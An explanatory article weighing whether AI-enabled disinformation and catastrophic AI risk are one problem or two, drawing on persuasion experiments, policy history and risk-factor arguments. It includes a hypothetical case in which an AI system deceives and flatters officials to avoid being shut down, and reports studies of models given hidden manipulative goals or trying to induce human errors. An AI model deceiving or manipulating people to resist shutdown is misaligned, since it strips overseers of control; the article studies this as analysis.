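# AI-enabled disinformation and catastrophic AI risk: one problem or two?

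## What disinformation, manipulation and catastrophic AI risk mean

AI-enabled disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads using AI in order to deceive. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, for example by helping a terrorist group engineer a pandemic or by escaping human control. Researchers, companies and governments have discussed the two side by side since the late 2010s. Some count disinformation among the large dangers of advanced AI, while others consider it a problem of media, elections and online platforms that is older than AI and needs its own remedies.

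Some of this disagreement is about facts and some of it is about words, so the words need settling first.

### Misinformation, manipulation and their neighbours

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a seller of garlic capsules invents the claim that garlic cures measles and posts it, the post is disinformation. A man who believes the post and forwards it to his sister is spreading only misinformation, even though the text is identical.

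Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them good reasons, and it can use true information. Suppose a campaign knows that a voter is afraid of crime. The night before the election, it sends the voter ten accurate reports of local burglaries but leaves out that burglary in the town has halved. The campaign has manipulated the voter even though every report would pass a fact-check.

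An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. A foreign ministry that runs two hundred accounts in the names of invented local residents is conducting one even if every post is accurate, because it is deceiving readers about who wrote the posts.

Definitions of manipulation differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledges that researchers dispute the distinction in practice. The frightened voter shows why, since that voter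 may know perfectly well who sent the burglary reports and for what purpose. A test based on awareness might therefore not count the reports as manipulation, while a test based on exploiting a weakness would.

Real examples also show that falsehood, deception and harm do not always occur together. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 94 left a substantively false or misleading understanding, which it calls a "broad disinformation effect", and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The term describes what audiences come to believe, regardless of what the maker intended. Only 46 items had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence or financial loss. The sample is a snapshot, so these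 proportions do not apply to AI content in general.

Intention is even harder to use as a test when the source is an AI system and no person is behind the particular message. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception in an AI system as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition refers to outputs and their effects, so one can call a system's answers deceptive without first deciding whether the system is conscious or can intend to deceive.

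### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, while laws and companies set other thresholds. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It differs from other catastrophic risks mainly in the chance of recovery, rather than the number of deaths. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie would class a permanent totalitarian regime as existential even if it killed far fewer people.

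Grey and Segerie list the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI-powered disinformation as a possible catastrophe. Their definition allows this because it counts the people affected. Someone who counts only deaths would exclude the example before looking at any evidence about how well propaganda works.

Misuse is harm by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, and the system may work as its makers intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which a system undermines the controls on it, rather than passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their control weakens. Neither has to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control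 Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition for planning emergency responses, but adds that even irreversible scenarios vary in severity and will not always lead to catastrophe.

Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight.

A risk factor, finally, is something that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being a catastrophe itself, as a dry summer does for forest fires. Grey and Segerie use the similar term "risk amplifier" for competitive pressure between developers, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. They classify disinformation separately, with deliberate campaigns under misuse and the gradual loss of any shared sense of what is true under the effects of AI on society as a whole. But disinformation could also fit the definition of a risk factor, for example if false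 rumours slowed a government's response to a pandemic.

### Three cases

General talk about "AI and disinformation" tends to run together situations with little in common. Three invented cases keep them apart.

In case A, a state uses AI to spread propaganda before an election in another country. A language model writes thousands of posts and comments in the voices of ordinary citizens, and software publishes them from fake accounts. This is both misuse and an influence operation. The campaign reaches millions of people over several months, but its effect on any one voter may be tiny. Journalists, platforms and rival parties have time to respond.

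In case B, someone releases a forged recording or order during a military crisis. An example is a recording in which one head of government seems to order an attack during a standoff between two nuclear-armed states. This too is misuse, but almost everything else differs. The forgery may need to deceive just a dozen officers and ministers, who may have minutes to decide. It only has to be believed until somebody acts on it, even if an investigation could later expose it. A partial precedent is a deepfake, meaning AI-made audio or video of something that never happened, which showed the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. Grey and Segerie mention it among notable AI incidents.

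In case C, an AI system starts to behave in ways its operators did not expect, and a small group of officials meets to decide whether to shut it down. The system persuades them not to. It might invent a danger in shutting it down, flatter the one member who is wavering, or choose which true facts to mention. The officials know that they are dealing with a machine, so a label reading "AI-generated" would give them no new information. No enemy is directing the conversation. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, along with deception and the evasion of oversight.

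In Case C, officials who leave the system running today have not lost control of it if they can still switch it off tomorrow. They could also have a good reason to wait. If the system were running a hospital's equipment, for example, it might give them an accurate warning about the patients, which would not be manipulation. The case becomes dangerous when the system persuades officials by deceit or by exploiting their weaknesses, and when the delay leaves them unable to reverse their decision.

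### Five questions in place of one

"One problem or two?" sounds like a single question. It is at least five.

1. Do the two share causes? That is, can disinformation help to bring a catastrophe about?
2. Do they share a level of severity? Disinformation, or an AI system's power to persuade, might or might not meet the tests that developers and governments set for severe AI risks.
3. Do they compete for attention? Money, staff and political will that go to one may be lost to the other, or concern about one may feed concern about the other.
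4. Do the same technical tools serve both?
5. Should the same laws and institutions handle both?

A person can answer the five questions differently. An analyst who worries about case B can say that the two concerns share causes but not severity, because a forged order is a risk factor and the war would be the catastrophe. A legislator might want a single regulator for both concerns because the same few companies build the models, while doubting that the two share a cause. One regulator can oversee different kinds of danger, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with lettuce and pacemakers.

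The answers are partly linked. If disinformation turned out to be a main route to catastrophe, money spent fighting it would also help prevent catastrophe, and the third question would matter much less. The answers can also change with the case. A watermark, a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI output later, might help a platform find the posts in case A, but it would add little in case C, where everyone already knows where the words come from. Two people who disagree about whether the tools are shared may have different cases in mind.

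### How the two concerns came together, 2018 to 2023

Disinformation and catastrophic AI risk were linked before ChatGPT. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies. Several worked at research centres that study existential risk, and others at the AI company OpenAI. The paper sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and listed targeted propaganda and doctored video as political threats in the same framework as automated hacking and swarms of small drones. It distinguished all these threats from the field of AI safety, which it described as concerned with unintended harm. In the terms above, disinformation entered the discussion as a form of misuse, separate from loss of control.

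A year later, this concern led OpenAI to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, explaining that it feared people would use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and faked social media posts. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had also co-written the 2018 survey.

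OpenAI first released a much smaller version of GPT-2. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners access to larger ones. It called this policy staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one before the next. MIT Technology Review later reported that one group of partners, at Cornell University, had found that readers on average took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. This finding is about whether the text looks real, and doesn't show that it changes anyone's mind.

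In that announcement, OpenAI linked disinformation to larger dangers through its decision about releasing the model, without arguing that fake news could kill millions. The company presented the decision as an experiment in publication norms, compared it with debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and expected such concerns to grow over time. Disinformation was a case where a developer could already practise holding a model back to prevent misuse.

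By 2023 the two concerns were appearing together. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" In the same paragraph, they asked whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Their demands also covered both concerns, and included watermarking and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

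On 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence does not mention disinformation, but in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation among the immediate risks and urged governments to also confront the threat to human existence.

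The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both texts, and that autumn he explained how one person can hold both concerns. His essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), sorted harms by whose aims conflict. When a malicious operator uses AI against society, the operator's aims conflict with everyone else's, and Bengio listed election influence alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons in this category. When a system does damage that its operator never wanted, such as political polarisation, the operator's aims conflict with the machine's. In loss of control, the machine's aims conflict with those of both the operator and society.

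After separating these cases, Bengio connected two of them. The essay describes hypothetical armies of AI "trolls" that study people's online presence and draw them into dialogue to sway their politics or get them to act. The passage is about defence against rogue AIs, so the system using the methods of case A is closer to the one in case C. Bengio also argued that authoritarian governments, with no checks on their leaders, are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. On that view, whatever weakens democracy raises the risk of catastrophe. However, the means of repression Bengio names in that argument are surveillance, AI-driven policing and military weapons. Extending the argument to disinformation would require evidence that AI propaganda actually weakens democracies.

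Governments addressed both concerns at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration mentions deceptive content twice, first after a list of issues such as fairness, bias and privacy, and again in its passage on the most capable models. That passage names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern and adds that such models "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The word "amplify" implies that disinformation is an existing danger that AI makes worse.

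The declaration grouped these risks together, but the summit discussed them in separate roundtables. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one roundtable covered misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as its examples, and another covered loss of control. A third, on AI's integration into society, covered election disruption, although a deliberate campaign like case A is misuse by any ordinary definition. The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, while the group on society reported that known frontier AI already posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy". The loss-of-control group used "existential" to refer to the survival or future of humanity, and the group on society used it to refer to the survival of a form of government.

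## How well AI persuades, and what it has changed outside experiments

The warning at Bletchley that AI threatened democracy rests partly on the idea that AI can change people's minds. Researchers have since tested that idea on more than 100,000 people. In text conversations, current models persuade better than champion debaters. But when a chatbot inserted an argument into its users' everyday conversations over eight weeks, their opinions barely changed. The two results are compatible because persuading a population takes more than being persuasive in a conversation.

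### AI against debaters and canvassers

Most persuasion experiments share a design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of ten points means that average agreement ended up ten points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten switched sides.

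*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten stances on British policy, and the AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

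All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
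|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

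The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Donating is real behaviour, but these sums were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that votes or large donations may be harder to win. They tested only typed conversations between strangers, so a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better.

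### What makes a model persuasive

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The reason claims persuade people is less clear. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or a long list might just look like a strong case.

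An earlier, larger study had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and separately varied several possible causes of persuasiveness.

Model scale had a modest effect on persuasiveness. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. How the developer trained the model afterwards could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

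The researchers also trained directly for persuasion, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would shift opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of the open models they tested by 2.3 points on average. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama and run it privately, so the government in case A would need neither a leading company's best system nor its permission.

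Simple instructions also made models more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the participant's age, politics and stated reasons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because some studies report gains of around 3 points. Researchers also disagree about whether dialogue is more persuasive. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word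 message, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its overall share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

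The evidence suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers ordered one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. Someone who asks a model only to be convincing may therefore spread misinformation without intending to deceive anyone about the facts.

Listeners are a weak safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants felt their partner had lied. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a campaign has little to gain from lying or to lose from being careless about accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so the trade-off does not always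 hold.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

A change of mind is not proof of manipulation. Someone who hears 37 accurate and relevant facts may have 37 good reasons to think again. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation more directly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They used two measures:

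- **Propensity** is how often the model tries to manipulate. The researchers counted replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency.
- **Efficacy** is how far participants' beliefs or actions change. The actions included signing a petition and giving up part of a bonus.

One group of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use the tactics. A second group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, with no mention of the tactics. A third group read one-sided information on flip cards, a more demanding comparison than an unrelated chat because the cards can persuade too.

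In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a tactic when the instructions called for one, compared with 8.8% when they did not. A language model classified the replies, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

Using more tactics did not reliably bring more success. On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards at changing beliefs and winning signatures, with no significant difference between them, and neither significantly increased donations. Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and replies that vilified an outside group with more. These are only correlations, and a model might, for instance, appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting.

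Results also varied with the subject and the country. The model was most effective in an exercise about investing in fictitious funds and least effective on health supplements. On supplements, the version without tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding found propensity just as hard to generalise in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026). They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, and a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another.

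Another weakness of the efficacy measure is that it cannot show how many participants the model manipulated. It counts every change of mind, whether a trick or a sound argument caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the work, King (2026) notes that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them, although the company uses such tests to track a capability threshold for manipulation.

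### From one conversation to an electorate

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part, but a political campaign has to find its own audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore divide persuasion into two steps, because a voter must receive a message before accepting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the second step by comparing chatbots with human-made videos in two experiments with 10,417 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a teacher's three-minute appeal on immigration, and no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but they judged traditional methods much easier to expand.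 Their chatbots ran on Anthropic models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be more convincing, but campaigns would still have to get voters to talk to them.

Persuasion also wears off. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The increase in charitable giving had also disappeared.

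The effect on society therefore depends on the effect per conversation, the number of people reached, and the share of the effect that lasts. The example below multiplies these quantities for two campaigns before a referendum, using invented numbers.

| Invented example: 10 million voters | Chatbot campaign | Advertising campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 200,000 (2%) | 6,000,000 (60%) |
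| Won over at first, per 100 reached | 10 | 1 |
| Share still won over on polling day | 25% | 25% |
| Lasting converts | 5,000 | 15,000 |

For the chatbot campaign, the calculation is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or one voter in every 2,000. In a laboratory, the chatbot would seem ten times as persuasive as the advertisement, but it wins a third as many votes because so few people talk to it.

Even 5,000 converts could decide a very close referendum. If they all moved from No to Yes, the gap between the two sides would change by 10,000 votes. The number of converts also depends heavily on reach. If half the electorate had the same conversation with a chatbot they already used every day, there would be 125,000 lasting converts. These estimates assume that the people a campaign reaches are as persuadable as those in the experiment, but people who choose to discuss politics at length may have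 firmer opinions than most.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Companies that run popular chatbots already have the audience that a disinformation campaign would need to buy. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could try something similar more subtly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot could covertly change users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,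 whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

That single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. Measured as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point. The uncertainty range for the covert effect was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it might have been zero on that question. It was barely detectable on a broader scale of three questions.

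One obstacle was reaching people with the argument. The researchers had picked basic income because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but by the end 40% of the group had still never encountered it.

But the argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the argument at 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but their views shifted no more. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion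 depends on the number of claims made, and it is hard to make many claims discreetly.

The covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would risk driving its customers away. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences were under 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and trust and actual use did not measurably fall during the experiment.

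The study probably exaggerated the danger by testing views on basic income, which few Americans hold firmly, and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the model for persuasion, which worked in the opposite direction. A side experiment also suggests that slanted answers are more effective when the user raises the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Opinion shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

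### Elections and influence operations

Some researchers have tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

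This result differs from Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots only match advertisements, but the two teams made different comparisons. Lin's team compared chatbots that argued for candidates with the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot and specific policy advertisements in the same experiment. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real political setting. Lin's study measured the effect of chatbots on voters who talked to them, so it does not show how AI affected the election result in any of the three countries.

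Few voters seem to have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so half a per cent is still a great many conversations, but a chatbot that discussed the election only when users mentioned it would seldom discuss it.

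Evidence of impact is also weak for campaigns of fake accounts, as in case A. Bengio and colleagues conclude that real-world attempts at AI manipulation are well documented, but find little systematic evidence that they are widespread or more effective than human-made content. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found few signs that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of content that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated.

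One plausible explanation is that getting a text in front of readers often costs more than writing it, and AI has mainly made the writing cheaper. Readers also see competing messages, and they have more reason to be careful about beliefs that affect their own lives than about answers in a survey. The quality of the writing is unlikely to be the reason. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda had an effect of about 21 points, close to the 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans.

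These figures have gaps. The 1% share includes only content that someone flagged and a classifier then recognised as AI-made, so the most convincing material is the most likely to be missing. A company can investigate accounts on its own service, but not a model that someone downloads and runs privately. The assessment by Bengio and colleagues dates from February 2026, nine months before the midterms. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which is closer to the method that works best in experiments.

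Small effects on votes are especially hard to detect. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and could not distinguish a one-point shift from no shift, though one point can decide an election. A real election has no control group in which the same voters experience the same campaign without AI. Slow changes are even harder to detect. If AI content gradually made people distrust all news, an experiment's control group would be exposed to it too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the damage.

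We also can't learn much about cases B and C from average effects on the public. In both cases, a handful of officials make one decision, so limited reach and fading effects offer little protection. The closest experiment listed by Bengio and colleagues had only 108 participants, who worked for 30 minutes on realistic tasks with documents of 40,000 words. An AI system that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

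## How disinformation could contribute to a catastrophe

Disinformation could help cause a catastrophe even if it rarely changes votes, because most of the routes researchers propose don't depend on elections. On the slow route, falsehood and distrust build up over years until a society can no longer cope with a danger such as a pandemic. On the fast route, a forged message arrives during a military crisis, as in case B.

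### The risk-factor argument

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) is an early account of the slow route. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which includes anything that leaves people less able to respond to a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them towards using nuclear weapons or developing biological ones.

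Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied this idea to AI that already existed, especially the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Later writers have changed the details, but the argument has four basic steps:

1. AI worsens the information that people rely on.
2. Worse information weakens trust and makes collective decisions harder.
3. Societies that decide badly handle other dangers badly.
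4. The combined harm can be catastrophic.

In a pandemic, for example, quarantine and mass vaccination work only if the public cooperates, and people who believe false rumours about a vaccine may refuse it. Polarisation can also make elected representatives unwilling to compromise, which can stop laws against serious dangers from passing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented this as a hypothesis. They mapped possible causes without estimating how likely each was, and they said little about how AI might help.

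### Is demand the limit?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), a well-known critique of the claim that AI worsens people's information, argues that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were plentiful and free long before generative AI, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. These users can easily find reliable news but reject it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. If so, most of the additional false articles that AI produces would go unread.

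Better fakes would face a similar limit. AI can improve reliable journalism too, and people see far more reliable content than misleading content. Simon and colleagues therefore estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

One reply is that people seldom want falsehoods as such. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), they often want information that is easy to get and useful for their goals, and a propagandist who can ignore the facts has more freedom to supply it. This kind of demand can rise suddenly. The online magazine South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked in May 2025 when television falsely reported a Pakistani strike on her home town. She wanted to know what was happening at home, and no one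 had yet checked the report.

The critique also applies better to AI that writes content than to AI that distributes it. Simon and colleagues identify reaching people as the bottleneck, and a recommender system can ease it by showing a false post to millions who never searched for it. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Their argument is therefore strong against the prediction that easily produced text alone will mislead everyone, but weaker for emergencies and countries with few independent news outlets.

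### Trust, and how societies adapt

Even if AI spreads more falsehoods, they may not be the cause of distrust. Simon and colleagues treat low trust as a reason people seek out misinformation, which reverses the second step of the argument. If they are right, removing the false content would leave most of the distrust.

Disinformation and the social problems it causes could also reinforce each other. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a possible loop in which disinformation makes a society work less well, unemployment rises, and alienated people become more open to disinformation. The paper does not estimate the loop's strength, and the loop might fade. If each round produced only half as much new distrust as the last, the total would never exceed twice the amount produced in the first round.

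A second objection is that societies adapt. People have always been able to fake photographs and film, and Simon and colleagues point out that journalism developed ways to cope with both. They add that the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, is not new either. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of a damaging recording of himself years before convincing deepfakes were common. Whether such a denial works seems to depend more on partisanship than on technology.

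But adaptation takes time and needs institutions that want to get the facts right. Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, so their reassurance is weaker where those professionals lose funding or independence. They also warn that exaggerated alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news, so careless warnings about disinformation could add to the problem.

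### Which dangers would become worse?

How much a loss of trust matters depends on who has to respond to the danger. Millions of people must change their behaviour in a pandemic, and cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires broad political agreement, but deflecting an asteroid would need only a few governments and their engineers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accordingly expect AI to have no significant effect on natural risks such as asteroids, apart from its general effect on politics. For nuclear weapons, they emphasise cybersecurity and rivalry between states more than public opinion.

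COVID-19 is their main evidence that misinformation hampers the response to a disaster. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely, but their spread does not show how many deaths they caused, or how many of those deaths involved AI. A disaster can also make a society more careful. Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, though he sets this possibility aside to study how things could go badly wrong. The third step is therefore most convincing for pandemics, including engineered ones. AI might help an attacker make the pathogen and then help someone else spread rumours about the vaccine.

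### Decisive and accumulative risk

The last step, from harm to catastrophe, is the most speculative. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how it could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

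Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to trace the accumulative path. She illustrates it with an invented world in 2040:

1. **Separate disturbances begin.** Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible. Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments have expanded surveillance.
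2. **The disturbances spread.** Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so trouble in one reaches the others. For example, mass unemployment puts pressure on governments.
3. **They reinforce each other.** Citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Each new problem leaves less capacity to correct the next.
4. **The system crosses a threshold.** An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

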